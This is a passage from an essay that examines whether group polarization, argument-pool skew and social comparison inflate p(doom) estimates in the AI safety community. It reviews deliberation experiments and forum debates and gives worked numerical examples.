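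On a scale from 0 to 14, people who wanted to restrict immigration became 0.67 points more permissive after talking only to others who wanted the same. Group polarization predicts that they would become more restrictive. Permissive people in like-minded groups did become more permissive, but only slightly. In mixed groups, restrictive participants became much more permissive, moving from 4.33 to 6.12, while permissive participants didn't change.

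All the clear changes were therefore in the permissive direction, whichever side people had started on. A general pull towards permissiveness explains this better than a tendency for discussion to moderate opinions. The briefing left out statistics on crime and unemployment, the rules stressed respect for others, and the strongest opponents of immigration were the most likely to stay at home. A briefing can favour one side through its choice of topics even if every sentence is neutral, so an introduction to AI risk that is meant to be balanced could do the same.

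Becoming more extreme isn't necessarily a sign of bad reasoning either. *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?* (Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2017), a later analysis of the same event, found that people who became more extreme and people who became more moderate had both learned from the discussion, and that group pressure had hardly affected either group.

A second Finnish experiment isolated the effect of the rules. Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues (2018), in *Samtal om svenskan*, had 187 Finnish speakers discuss the status of the Swedish language in Finland for two hours, in groups whose members were either all for Swedish or all against it. Half of the participants, chosen at random, had discussion rules and an active moderator. The others talked freely with a passive moderator.

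The groups without rules became more extreme by an average of 0.31 points on a 14-point scale, while the groups with rules became more moderate by 0.16. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only about 3% of the scale. It was larger on some questions. Opponents of Swedish became more doubtful without rules, and less doubtful with them, that having two languages benefits Finland's economy, which is at least partly a question of fact. *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* (2019) reports the same pattern, but it appears to draw on the same event, so it shouldn't count as a replication.

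In the most surprising recent result, from the 2026 preprint *Deliberation and Polarization*, even like-minded groups without a moderator moved towards the middle. *Deliberation in Group Decisions* (Jachimowicz and Puppe, 2025), evidently an earlier write-up of the same experiment, gives the details. Each of 216 participants, mostly students, had ten points, worth €5 in total, and decided how many to keep and how many to give to a local refugee organisation. They decided alone, then in groups of three after an anonymous chat, and then alone again.

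In groups of selfish people, members kept an average of 9.04 points when they first decided alone, 7.19 in the group vote and 8.58 when they decided alone again. In groups of generous people, the averages were 2.94, 3.42 and 2.86. Both kinds of group moved towards an even split in the vote, but the final private choices didn't differ significantly from the original ones.

An even split of money is an obvious compromise that nobody has to argue for, and there is no such compromise for estimates of p(doom). The selfish groups were also so close to the maximum of ten that they could hardly have become more selfish. So this experiment is weak evidence about how people form beliefs. It is stronger evidence that people go along with a group in public while keeping their own view, which is a reason to distrust estimates that members of any community give in front of each other.

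Opinions can also drift back after a longer event. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues describe a long weekend in which more than 500 American voters discussed five major issues. A year later, participants had mostly returned to their earlier policy views, according to PolicyEd. But these voters had gone home to their old friends and newspapers, whereas people who work in AI safety keep talking about AI at work, so any effect of discussion on them has less chance to wear off.

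### Which conditions matter

The sizes of the shifts are easier to compare as percentages of the scale each experiment used. A positive number means that a group moved further towards its own side:

| Experiment | Safeguards | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Schkade and colleagues, conservatives on the climate treaty | None | More than 20% |
| Schkade and colleagues, liberals on the climate treaty | None | About 3% |
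| Lindell and colleagues, free discussion of Swedish | Briefing | 2% |
| Lindell and colleagues, discussion of Swedish with rules | Briefing, rules, active moderator | −1% |
| Grönlund and colleagues, restrictive like-minded groups | Briefing, rules, active moderator | −5% |
| Luskin and colleagues, deliberative polls | Briefing, moderator, experts, mixed groups | −2% |

The Colorado conservatives are an outlier. If their result were typical, a few conversations could account for most of the difference between safety researchers and other AI researchers. But if 2% is typical, discussion would have to work differently, or over a much longer time, to matter much.

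Balanced material doesn't seem to be enough to prevent polarization. Everyone in the experiment on Swedish received the same neutral information, and the free groups polarized anyway. The other groups had both rules and an active moderator, and Lindell and colleagues didn't test which of the two accounted for the difference.

By this standard the AI safety community is somewhere in between. Its main forums have moderators and strong norms about giving reasons, and people there criticise each other's arguments at length. But forum moderators mostly remove spam and rude comments, while the moderators in Finland were there to draw out quiet participants and keep the discussion open. The rules in Finland also asked people to consider views other than their own. Few AI safety reading groups probably have someone whose job is to make sure the case against worrying about AI gets considered.

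Members of the AI safety community often work, live and socialise together, and they clearly share an identity. Sunstein expects shared identity to enlarge the shift in views that deliberation produces.

The evidence is thinnest on the effects of repeated discussion. All of these experiments lasted hours or days, and Lindell and colleagues concede that real enclaves form over a much longer period. Shifts can't keep adding up at the same size, since one more fall as large would have taken the Colorado conservatives to the bottom of the scale. People who have discussed a question for years have also heard most of what their colleagues have to say about it. Some research suggests that established groups, and groups discussing familiar problems, polarize less than new ones.

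If that is right, discussion would raise a newcomer's estimate in the first months and then have little further effect unless new arguments or events came up, as they often have in AI.

### From attitudes to probabilities

Most of these experiments measured how strongly people favour something. A p(doom) is a probability, and it is less obvious that discussion affects probability estimates in the same way. In 1988 the psychologist Helmut Lamm summarised eleven of his group's experiments, some of them on probability estimates, in *A Review of Our Research on Group Polarization*. Almost all eleven found group polarization, but one of the experiments on probabilities shows that the result depends on what we count.

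In *Group Influences on Probability Judgments Concerning Social and Political Change*, Lamm and Trommsdorff asked 46 male students in Mannheim to estimate the probability that each of 14 hopeful statements would be true in the year 2000. One statement was that Israelis and Arabs would live together in peace. A few months later, 33 of the students discussed the statements in nine small groups and tried to agree on a joint estimate for each. The other 13 answered again without discussion.

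Before the discussion, the average estimate in a group was 19 percentage points from 50%. Afterwards it was 28 points away. Members' own estimates were about 28 points from 50% both before and after, so members had not, on average, become more certain that an event would or wouldn't happen. At first, some of their estimates were above 50% and others below, and these differences partly cancelled out in the group's average. When the members agreed on a number, the cancelling stopped and the average became more extreme.

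Older data produced the same contradiction. Nathan Kogan and Michael Wallach found in 1966 that discussion made individual judgments slightly less extreme, if anything. When Willem Doise reanalysed their data five years later, he found that the groups' averages had become more extreme. For AI safety, the individual measure is relevant to why a particular researcher says 60%, and the group measure to why the community's average is high.

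The students who had no discussion became less confident on the second try, moving closer to 50%. Compared with them, the students who had talked gave more extreme answers, though the difference was only just significant. Perhaps discussion mainly stops people from doubting their first guess, but it's hard to say more with only nine groups and 13 controls.

Probabilities also raise a problem that attitude scales avoid. To test for group polarization, we need to know which way people lean to begin with. As Sunstein points out, experimenters usually treat the midpoint of their scale as neutral, which for Lamm and Trommsdorff was 50%. The median in the February 2026 poll of community leaders was 25%. If 50% is neutral, these leaders lean towards thinking that humanity will survive, and group polarization predicts that discussion will make them more optimistic.

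But people who suspect the community of group polarization mean that its members lean towards worry compared with everyone else. If the neutral point is the 5% median among AI authors, 25% is a strong lean towards doom, and polarization should push it higher. Both choices of neutral point are defensible, but they give opposite predictions. A statement such as "catastrophic risks from AI are overstated" avoids this ambiguity, and the safety researchers in Field's survey clearly rejected it. A test for polarization in AI safety would therefore be better if it asked about such statements as well as p(doom).

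Discussing a threatening outcome may also make people more pessimistic, for a reason that doesn't depend on a neutral point. In a 1970 experiment, Lamm, Trommsdorff and Kogan asked groups to estimate the chance that a risky action, such as an operation or a stock purchase, would succeed. The groups gave lower chances after discussion. The researchers thought that people faced with a threatening outcome use the discussion to look for things that could go wrong. The students who forecast the year 2000 didn't become more pessimistic, and Lamm and Trommsdorff suggest that this was because nobody had to imagine a disaster.

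Building a very powerful AI system is much more like a dangerous operation than like a list of hopes for West Germany. The 1970 result comes from only nine groups, so it may not hold up. If it does, talking about AI risk would make people more worried, whatever they thought beforehand. Even a group of sceptics should become more worried, provided that they spent the time discussing how things could go wrong.

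## Persuasive arguments and the argument pool of AI safety forums

Discussion may make people more worried about AI because they hear new reasons for worry. The psychologists Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur developed a general version of this explanation, called persuasive-arguments theory, in the 1970s. It doesn't require anyone to conform or argue dishonestly. Newcomers to the AI safety community could weigh everything they hear fairly and still end up too worried if they hear most of the arguments for a high estimate of the risk but only some of those against.

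### How new arguments move people

An argument pool is all the arguments for and against a position that members of a group could bring up. Arguments differ in which side they support, how persuasive they are and how likely any given person is to know them already. A person's opinion depends on the balance of the arguments they have in mind (Pedraza, Saintier and colleagues, 2024, *Analytical insights from a model of opinion formation*). Discussion changes that opinion only if it brings up arguments that are new to the person.

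Suppose three people all know the same argument against worrying about AI, which is that someone could always switch it off. Each also knows a different argument for worrying. If the arguments are equally strong, all three start out undecided. After they share their arguments, each knows three for worrying and one against, so they all lean towards worry. If they had started with the same argument for worrying and a different one each against it, the conversation would have reassured them.

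Real groups usually start out leaning one way, so most of the arguments their members can share favour that side. *Opinion Polarization by Learning from Social Feedback* (2017) points out that Sunstein's prediction about like-minded groups relies on this.

Vinokur and Burnstein (1978), in *Novel argumentation and attitude change*, tested whether novelty makes arguments more persuasive, using dilemmas like the engineer's job offer. People found arguments that were both valid and new more persuasive than arguments that were only one or the other. When people read a set of valid arguments, their opinions moved towards the side that the new ones favoured. Group pressure is unlikely to explain this shift, because they were only reading. In *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization*, Burnstein and Vinokur argue that new arguments are enough to explain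 group polarization, but other psychologists disagree.

Novelty matters for AI risk because, for a long time, the obvious arguments were reassuring and the unfamiliar ones gave reasons to worry. Almost anyone can think of unplugging a dangerous machine, but few people come up with instrumental convergence by themselves. Even a reading list with equally many good arguments on each side could therefore have made newcomers more worried.

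This imbalance has probably shrunk since warnings about AI reached the newspapers. Many people who join in 2026 already know the basic case for worry but may not have heard the technical reasons for optimism. If so, the same course should raise risk estimates less today than it would have ten years ago.

The theory also explains why mixed groups behave differently. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments in which 455 students discussed topics in groups of opposed camps. The camps moved towards each other far more than the groups polarized. The camps converged less on popular topics, perhaps because the students had already heard more of the arguments.

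### How a fair-minded reader can overshoot

Suppose there are 16 equally strong arguments about AI risk, 10 for a high estimate and 6 against. A newcomer to a one-sided forum knows 3 of the arguments for and 2 of those against. Forum members present 8 for and 3 against, including all 5 that the newcomer already knows.

The last column of the table converts the arguments into an estimate. The calculation assumes that someone who has heard no arguments would estimate 5%, that each argument for a high estimate multiplies the odds by 1.5, and that each argument against one divides them by 1.5.

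| | For | Against | Share for | p(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer on arrival | 3 | 2 | 60% | 7% |
| Newcomer after reading the forum | 8 | 3 | 73% | 29% |
| Someone who knows the full pool | 10 | 6 | 62.5% | 21% |

The newcomer ends up leaning further towards worry than someone who knows all the arguments. The size of this error depends on the measure. Most of the rise in the share of arguments for worry is a mistake, because that share is only 62.5% in the full pool. But about two-thirds of the rise in the estimate in the last column is justified, because the full pool would have raised it from 7% to 21%. So a clearly skewed forum can still bring its readers closer to the estimate that all the arguments support.

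The overshoot would disappear if the forum never voiced the newcomer's two objections. The newcomer would then have eight arguments for and five against, so 62% would be in favor. But people forget arguments that nobody around them repeats. *Validating argument-based opinion dynamics with survey experiments* (2022) describes a model by Mäs and Flache with 60 arguments, of which each person keeps only ten in mind. Those ten change as people talk, mostly to others who share their opinion, and the population can split into opposing camps.

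Forgetting can also stop a group from shifting at all. In Pedraza and colleagues' model, a person who picks up a random argument from another member also drops one of their own at random. Arguments for one side then spread no faster than arguments for the other, so the group's average opinion stays the same however long the members talk. An AI safety community that worked like this could become more worried only if people who were more worried joined or new arguments came in from outside.

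Few readers are as fair-minded as the one in the example. *Biased processing and opinion polarization* (2022) uses experiments on the energy debate to model people who more readily accept arguments that fit their existing attitude. Someone like this who joins a forum already worried about AI could become more worried even if the forum's arguments are balanced.

*A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (2023) warns that researchers too often treat surprising results, such as shifts towards extremes, as signs of irrationality. In its simulation, agents weigh evidence perfectly but follow different rules about what to pass on, such as sharing whatever had the most impact. A forum whose members all followed this rule could heavily filter its argument pool without anyone reasoning badly or meaning to mislead.

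### Arguments that never come up

Persuasive-arguments theory assumes that people in a discussion tell each other what the others don't know. In the 1980s, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus found that people often don't do this. Stasser and Titus studied what psychologists now call hidden profiles, in which the facts everyone knows favour one option, while the facts only one member knows would show that another is better.

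For example, four people might all know the same two good things about one job candidate, while each knows a different good thing about a second. Together they have four reasons to choose the second candidate and two to choose the first, but each person arrives with two reasons for the first and only one for the second. Groups like this rarely find the better option, because they spend most of their discussion on what everyone already knows.

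Groups tend to discuss facts that many members know more than facts only one member knows, partly because more people can mention the widely known ones. If each of four people has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact all four know has a 76% chance of coming up, while a fact only one knows has a 30% chance. People may also think better of a colleague who mentions things they recognise. This bias towards shared facts is stronger for matters of judgment, such as p(doom), than for questions with a demonstrably correct answer.

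If members of AI safety forums behave like this, they mostly repeat arguments that the others have heard, so discussion should polarize them less than the theory implies. But an objection that only a few people know, such as a chip engineer's reason why a particular takeover scenario would fail, may never come up. A written forum has an advantage over a meeting here, because if the engineer posts the objection once, people can still find it years later.

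### What the forums and courses contain

Ahmed and colleagues published a 2024 study of how the AI safety field grows and produces knowledge. According to Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, they looked at web forums and career advising, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports that the study described close-knit networks, shared jargon, heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a risk that everyone comes to think alike. A skewed argument pool would be likely in such conditions, but the study is an ethnography, a description of a community's practices, and counting arguments would need a different method.

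A group of researchers came closer to measuring content by classifying 884 LessWrong posts tagged "ai-risk" or "alignment" from the year before and the year after the release of ChatGPT. A program sorted the posts by whether the danger they discussed was abstract, such as a superintelligence with the wrong goals, or tangible, such as criminals using a chatbot to write malware. By the simplest count, the share of posts about tangible dangers rose from 28.5% to 39.5% after the release.

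Both categories are about danger, and the program had to label every post abstract or tangible, even one arguing that AI will probably turn out fine. So we can't use the results to look for a skew. They do suggest that members take up new topics when the technology changes, which exposes even long-standing members to new arguments.

LessWrong's voting system could skew which arguments readers see. Users earn points called karma from other people's votes, and those with more karma have stronger votes. Posts with more votes are easier to find. If established members are more worried about AI than other users and vote for conclusions they like, sceptical posts will be harder to find. Users are expected to be charitable to opposing arguments, which should counteract this, but nobody seems to have published a test of whether equally good posts on each side get equal votes.

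Individual votes can go the other way. One commenter downvoted *When the Alarm Bell Is Silenced*, a post about resistance to warnings of extinction, partly over its attitude to academic rigour. The commenter had looked extensively at the reasoning behind such warnings and called it "incredibly weak".

Introductory courses may matter more than forums, since they determine what many newcomers read first. Their reading lists would be fairly easy to analyse, but no one seems to have published a count of the arguments in them either.

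Some objections may have dropped out of the discussion because members consider them settled. *AGI Ruin*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists reasons to expect disaster. Yudkowsky writes that people tell him to stop arguing for basic premises because the part of the audience they consider important already accepts them. He advises readers who don't see why instrumental convergence is true to find a different introduction.

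Writers in every mature subject take some premises for granted. Biologists, for example, don't defend evolution at the start of each paper. But when writers on AI safety forums do this, newcomers may read a premise many times and the best objection to it once or never.

### Why refutations change so little

Critics complain that the case for AI doom persists whatever objections they raise. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) write in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that they wanted to engage with people who think their work will destroy the world, but found no standard argument to respond to. They responded instead to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which they considered the closest thing to a definitive statement.

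In *Against Doom & Pause AI*, a 2026 annotated list of counterarguments, Gyges recommends an essay by the blogger 1a3orn on "undefeatable" arguments for AI doom. In Gyges's summary, people believe in inevitable doom more because the idea is compelling than because of any particular argument. Gyges adds that these believers should have become less worried when language models turned out to understand human intentions, and when advanced AI turned out to need far more electricity than anyone could use in a basement.

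Persuasive-arguments theory suggests that someone who reads a good rebuttal and hardly changes their mind may be reasoning well. Suppose a reader knows eight arguments for a high estimate of AI risk and three against. Counted equally, 73% of the arguments support the high estimate. If a critic refutes one of the eight, that share falls to 70%, and the critic would have to refute five to make the two sides even.

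This defence works only if the arguments are independent. If all eight assume that advanced AIs will have goals of their own, a believer who hears a strong objection to that assumption should become less confident in all of them, rather than reject just one. Some of the best criticism therefore addresses assumptions that many arguments share. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, for instance, examines what it would mean for an AI to be goal-directed, and whether that would bring it into conflict with people.

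Other believers don't fit the theory. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* is by someone who has thought about the problem since 2008 and finds the arguments on both sides bad, but still believes that AI will probably kill or disempower everyone unless people specifically design it not to, or never build it. If many members think like this, their estimates depend on something other than the balance of arguments they have heard, perhaps a strong intuition or trust in other people's judgment.

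### The dispute over missing counterarguments

In a post on high risk estimates, Sempere wrote that a small, intelligent community has spent a lot of time producing convincing arguments for AI risk, and that no community has put the same effort into arguments against it. The post led to a long dispute in the comments about whether counterarguments are missing from the pool.

Sempere had also heard enthusiasts say that each newcomer rejects the case for AI risk for a different reason, and that talking through that objection is enough to convince them. The newcomers might have a strong counterargument if they pooled their objections, but each of them argues with the community alone.

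A commenter who worked in research communications at MIRI replied that people may well have put more effort into arguing against AI risk than for it, but that this effort was shallower, the kind that goes into newspaper editorials and water-cooler chats. The commenter also thought that a tenfold difference in effort matters much less for the thousandth argument than for the tenth. Anyone willing to spend a few more minutes searching, the commenter argued, can find the main counterarguments and judge them on their merits.

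Sempere answered that no "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" pays people to show that MIRI is wrong. The commenter pointed to a list of reasons for optimism they had published in 2018. Another participant found one such post unimpressive compared with everything MIRI has written about the dangers.

The commenter replied that counting posts can't show bias, because an honest person who thinks doom is likely will mostly write about why. If critics distrust people who argue mostly for doom and also doubt the sincerity of people who argue both sides equally, no one could persuade them that the risk is high.

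The commenter also denied that MIRI's incentives favoured pessimism. MIRI was founded to speed up AI, and its first big donor, Peter Thiel, stopped supporting it after deciding that it had become too gloomy. Machine-learning researchers greatly outnumber people who work on extinction risk and have good reasons to argue that their field is safe. The commenter concluded that, among intellectuals at least, the overall pool of arguments probably tilts slightly against AI risk.

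Sempere thinks the problem may lie with the community as a whole even if each member argues in good faith, and did not mean to accuse anyone of dishonesty. Medieval scholars likewise produced many proofs of God's existence without a conspiracy.

The commenter is right that a lopsided count proves little, since a pool with ten good arguments for and six against should produce more posts for than against. But searching the internet can't turn up counterarguments that nobody has worked out yet. It also doesn't help newcomers who never search, because in persuasive-arguments theory people are moved by the arguments they hear, even if they could easily have found more.

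The point about diminishing returns is stronger, though it depends on how fast people run out of arguments. Suppose that with each year of work, people find a tenth of the good arguments still missing on one side. After 20 years of work on the case for AI risk and five on the case against, they would have found 88% of the arguments for and 41% of those against. If the work on each side then doubled, to 40 and 10 years, the figures would be 99% and 65%. The gap narrows, as the commenter expects, but only from 47 to 34 percentage points.

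New technology also adds arguments to both sides. The MIRI commenter thinks that deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, made doom more likely because it produces systems whose inner workings are hard to understand. Deep learning made Sempere somewhat less worried, because many older arguments assumed a different kind of AI.

People may keep some arguments for high estimates out of the pool as a precaution. According to a post on the Alignment Forum, some of the best arguments for expecting dangerous AI soon would also help someone build it, so responsible people keep them private. This may be true, but outsiders can't check how many such arguments exist or how good they are, so the claim gives them little reason to raise their own estimates.

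### Critics on the forums

The forums publish a lot of criticism, which is the best evidence against a severe skew. Barnett and colleagues' critique of the case for doom appears on the Effective Altruism Forum. Gyges's list appears on LessWrong under the title *Against Doom and Pause AI*, as does a post called *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*. A commenter there who works on the subject replied that estimates vary so wildly because people guess instead of reasoning about specific scenarios.

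People who are worried about AI also criticise each other. A commenter on *The Problem*, a post setting out the case for AI doom, objected that it assumed very fast progress and that its arguments therefore lacked important steps.

Critics also get some encouragement. The MIRI commenter thanked Sempere and called writing up such doubts "really good", before disagreeing at length. Someone at 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, agreed with much of the post. This person finds the arguments of very worried people persuasive, but their risk estimate is near 5% rather than higher partly because of concerns like Sempere's. The Transformer article that criticises the field's insularity also credits LessWrong and the Alignment Forum with detailed, good-faith discussions that are rare in traditional venues.

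Outside critics can expect a less friendly reception. When someone linked *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* on LessWrong, one commenter found it very poor and complained that it treated AI doomers as a single movement. That criticism may have been fair. But few outsiders spend years developing their arguments, so forum readers could judge every essay fairly and still come away with a weak impression of the other side.

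These examples show that counterarguments reach the forums, which makes an extreme skew in the argument pool unlikely. How many newcomers read them is less clear. Those who do will usually find replies underneath, and an objection is less persuasive next to its rebuttal. Posts that argue for high risk get critical replies too, but fewer readers have a motive to look for flaws in them when a forum has few sceptics.

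### How to measure the pool

A proper measurement would start with a list of arguments that doesn't come from the forums. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) shows one way to collect them, as it asked every participant the same questions about what will happen with AI. Researchers could put similar questions to people in AI safety, to sceptics and to AI researchers who have never taken a position. They should also pay some of the sceptics to develop their case for several months, because first reactions would miss the arguments that Sempere worries about.

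Researchers counting the arguments on AI safety forums would need a rule for what counts as one argument. In *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, Hanania lists reasons AI might not destroy humanity and gives each a probability, but concedes that one can divide the arguments however one likes. "Alignment is easy" could count as one argument or as several, one for each way of solving the problem. A sensible rule might treat two arguments as one if the same discovery would refute both.

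Raters from both camps should score each argument for validity without knowing who made it. People new to the subject could say which arguments they had already thought of. Vinokur and Burnstein's results suggest that valid but unfamiliar arguments will be the most persuasive, so simply counting arguments could miss an imbalance among those.

The researchers would also have to record what newcomers read in their first months, including course readings, popular posts and comments. A sceptical post with 50 readers shouldn't count as much as an introduction with 50,000. To test the voting system, they could compare the karma of posts that raters from both camps consider equally good.

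Material from outside the forums isn't a neutral standard either. According to *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf argue in their introduction to an issue of the journal *First Monday* that a small group of industrialists constrains what can appear in mainstream computer science publications. If they are right, a list of arguments drawn only from those publications would also have gaps.

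Comparing the share of each side's arguments that newcomers hear shows whether the forum skews the pool. In the worked example, they hear eight of the ten arguments for a high estimate (80%) and three of the six against (50%). If they heard half of each, they would hear five for and three against, which looks one-sided but matches the ratio in the full pool. Readers who knew the two percentages could correct for the skew by dividing the eight arguments by 0.8 and the three by 0.5 to get back to ten and six.

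## Social comparison and group identity

In social comparison, people learn where others stand and adjust their own positions to be well placed relative to the group's norm. This is the main rival to persuasive-arguments theory as an explanation of group polarization. For example, someone who joins an AI safety team and learns that most of her colleagues put p(doom) above 20% may raise her own estimate before hearing any of their reasons.

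Moving towards other people's estimates can be sensible, because the estimates of well-informed colleagues are evidence. If everyone moved to the average, the group's average would not change. But suppose four members put p(doom) at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, which averages 25%, and high estimates earn respect, so nobody wants to be below average. The two lower members then move up to 25%, the other two stay put, and the average rises to 30% without anyone offering an argument.

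### Keeping up with the norm

According to Hale (1984), in *Ambiguity As A Mediator of Choice Shift Processes*, the different versions of social comparison theory all hold that people want to have at least as much of an admired quality as the average member of their group, and that they start out believing they do. When they see the others' answers, some discover that they have less of it than average and shift their own answers to compensate.

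Many experiments support the claim that people hold false beliefs about what others would choose. Someone who would tell the engineer in Stoner's dilemma to take the job if the chance of success were at least 4 in 10 might guess that most people would want at least 5 in 10, and might admire a person who would accept 3 in 10. But this pattern appeared only when people gave their own answer before saying what others would choose and which answer they admired, so the questions may have helped create it.

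If the theory is right, seeing other people's answers should be enough to shift opinions. In several experiments, people saw the others' answers and then answered again, but their answers barely changed. In other experiments, answers shifted about half as much as they do after a discussion. Defenders of the theory replied that the participants had already committed themselves to an answer and didn't want to look fickle.

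David Myers and colleagues avoided this problem in 1974 by showing people an earlier group's answers before they gave any of their own. The second group's answers were more extreme than the first's, by about as much as after a discussion. In 1977 Myers showed the more extreme answers to a third group, whose answers were no more extreme than the second group's. If p(doom) estimates shift in the same way, a published poll could raise them once, but the next poll wouldn't necessarily raise them again.

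### The dispute with persuasive-arguments theory

Burnstein and Vinokur suggested another explanation for such results: people who see that others chose a riskier option may wonder why and think of arguments for it themselves. In 1975 the two researchers showed people others' choices, then asked some of them to come up with arguments about the dilemma and gave the rest an unrelated task. Only those who came up with arguments shifted.

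In a 1977 critique, the psychologists Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron objected that the unrelated task may also have kept people from thinking about the comparison. They also criticised an earlier experiment in which Burnstein and Vinokur had tried to hide participants' opinions from one another. Participants were told that some of them would have to argue for a position they didn't hold, but in fact everyone argued for their own. Opinions still shifted, which seemed to show that arguments alone were enough to shift them. But only 14% of the participants had no idea what the others thought, and 23% guessed that everyone was being sincere. When Sanders and Baron repeated the experiment, they found a shift on only one of five dilemmas.

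Sanders and Baron concluded that social comparison and persuasive arguments both matter in polarization. Comparison makes a shift in one direction attractive, and arguments make it easier for people to shift that way. In *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization*, Burnstein and Vinokur replied that polarization can occur without social comparison, and that social comparison alone doesn't produce it.

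A 1973 experiment by Burnstein, Vinokur and Yaacov Trope partly supports each side. Participants saw either 5 or 25 arguments, along with the positions of either one or five other people. More arguments produced larger shifts, while more positions made no difference overall. Yet people who saw five positions and few arguments still shifted. Hale thinks each side can still explain the other's experiments, which seems fair.

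Daniel Isenberg's 1986 meta-analysis of the published experiments found that both persuasive arguments and social comparison contribute to group polarization. Arguments had the larger effect in these experiments, with an average correlation with the shift in opinion of about 0.75, compared with 0.44 for social comparison. But a researcher can make either mechanism look stronger by supplying more arguments or a more impressive set of positions, so the two correlations don't measure the mechanisms' relative strength in ordinary life.

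Neither social comparison nor group identity fully explains group polarization. *Opinion Network Modeling and Experiment* (2020) points out that both theories predict polarization in every like-minded group that discusses a matter of judgment, regardless of how its members' opinions are initially distributed. *Frame-Induced Group Polarization in Small Discussion Networks* (2017) describes an experiment in which groups discussed how much to bet on a team that all their members had picked. Groups that had picked the favourite raised their bets, and raised them more when members had initially disagreed about the amount. Both theories would more naturally predict the same shift whether the group backed the favourite or the underdog.

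### Two camps in one discussion

When most of a group leans the same way, both theories predict a shift further in that direction. Vinokur and Burnstein saw that the theories make opposite predictions when a group is evenly split. If people compare themselves with their own camp, each camp should become more extreme and the gap should grow. If people respond to new arguments, the gap should shrink, because most of the arguments that are new to each camp come from its opponents.

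*Depolarization of attitudes in groups* found that opposing camps converged sharply. This is the best single piece of evidence that arguments matter more than social comparison.

The result counts against social comparison only if the students thought of their own camp as their group. If they compared themselves with everyone in the room, the norm would lie between the camps, and both theories would predict that the camps move closer.

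In *Knowing what to think by knowing who you are*, Abrams, Wetherell and colleagues (1990) found that opposed subgroups discussing a question converged less when the researchers drew attention to the division between them. A conversation between AI safety researchers and sceptical colleagues may therefore narrow their differences much more if they see one another as fellow computer scientists than if they see one another as "doomers" and "accelerationists" (people who want AI to develop faster).

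### Outsiders and the group prototype

Self-categorization theory, which the psychologist John Turner and colleagues developed in the 1980s, centres on the division between a group's members and outsiders. The theory holds that people who think of themselves as members of a group move towards its prototype, the position that best represents what members have in common and how they differ from outsiders. When the prototype is more extreme than the group's average position, ordinary conformity to it produces polarization.

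To find the prototype, the theory divides each member's average distance from outsiders by their average distance from the other members. The position with the highest ratio is the most typical of the group. Here is the calculation for the four members from before, with outsiders who are either less worried or more worried than they are:

| Member's p(doom) | Average distance from other members | Ratio if outsiders say 5% | Ratio if outsiders say 45% |
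|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 points | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 20% | 13.3 points | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| 30% | 13.3 points | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 40% | 20 points | 1.75 | 0.25 |

If the group compares itself with less worried outsiders, its most typical member is the one at 30%, so the group should move up from its average of 25%. If it compares itself with more worried outsiders, its most typical member is the one at 20%, so it should move down. If both sets of outsiders matter equally, the members at 20% and 30% are equally typical, and the group should stay in the middle. Hogg, Turner and Davidson (1990), in *Polarized Norms and Social Frames of Reference*, derived the same three predictions for groups that face risky outsiders, cautious outsiders or both.

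This theory predicts that campaigners for a pause in AI development will become more extreme, because they are more worried than almost everyone they argue with. Safety researchers at AI companies should polarize less, because they have pause campaigners on one side and accelerationists on the other. Members of the AI safety community disagree about whether it is wise to describe it as having two sides. If the theory is right, those who object have a point, because labeling the sides could push them apart.

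The evidence for the theory is mixed. Krizan and Baron (2006), in *Group polarization and choice-dilemmas*, had people discuss dilemmas like the engineer's and told some of them where an outside group stood. Being told this didn't change how much they polarized. Few participants thought about outsiders unless prompted, and those who identified more with their own group didn't conform to it more.

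But the experiment was about whether a fictional engineer should change jobs, and hardly anyone's identity depends on that. People who disagree about AI risk form rival camps, give each other nicknames and quarrel in public, and some members of the AI safety community have built their careers around their views. So although the experiment gives good reason to doubt that group identity causes all polarization, it is weaker evidence against its role in AI safety.

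### Hearing oneself say it

Discussion also gives people a chance to repeat their own opinions. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995), in *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*, tested whether repetition alone makes those opinions more extreme. They formed 35 groups of four students who broadly agreed on five political issues, such as cuts to the military budget. The students met in pairs 15 times, and each time both had half a minute to give an opinion on an assigned issue while the other listened. The schedule varied how often students spoke about an issue, from never to six times, almost independently of how often they heard others speak about it.

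Each time a student stated an opinion, their final answer moved another 0.09 points away from the middle of a 29-point scale. Stating it six times would add about half a point, or 2% of the scale, about as much as like-minded Finns moved in two hours of free discussion about Swedish. Hearing about an issue more often had no clear effect. Hearing about it from one more person added 0.21 points, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance.

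Repetition had the largest effect in groups whose members used each other's arguments. To check this, Brauer and colleagues ran a second study in which they told some groups to use each other's arguments and others not to. Repetition again polarized people more in the groups told to use them. People seem to find their own reasons especially convincing when they hear them from someone else.

People who work on AI safety repeatedly explain their views in talks, interviews, grant applications and conversations with relatives. If the effect of repetition carries over to them, those who speak often should become more extreme than equally well-informed colleagues who mostly read. Sceptics who give many interviews should likewise become more sceptical. The effect surely levels off, since nobody's estimate can keep rising by the same amount through hundreds of repetitions, but an experiment with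 at most six repetitions can't show where.

### p(doom) as a visible position

Most political opinions are hard to compare precisely, but members of the AI safety community ask each other for a p(doom), which reduces a complicated view to a number that anyone can compare with their own. Someone who reads that the median among community leaders is 25% is in much the same situation as the people to whom Myers showed an earlier group's answers.

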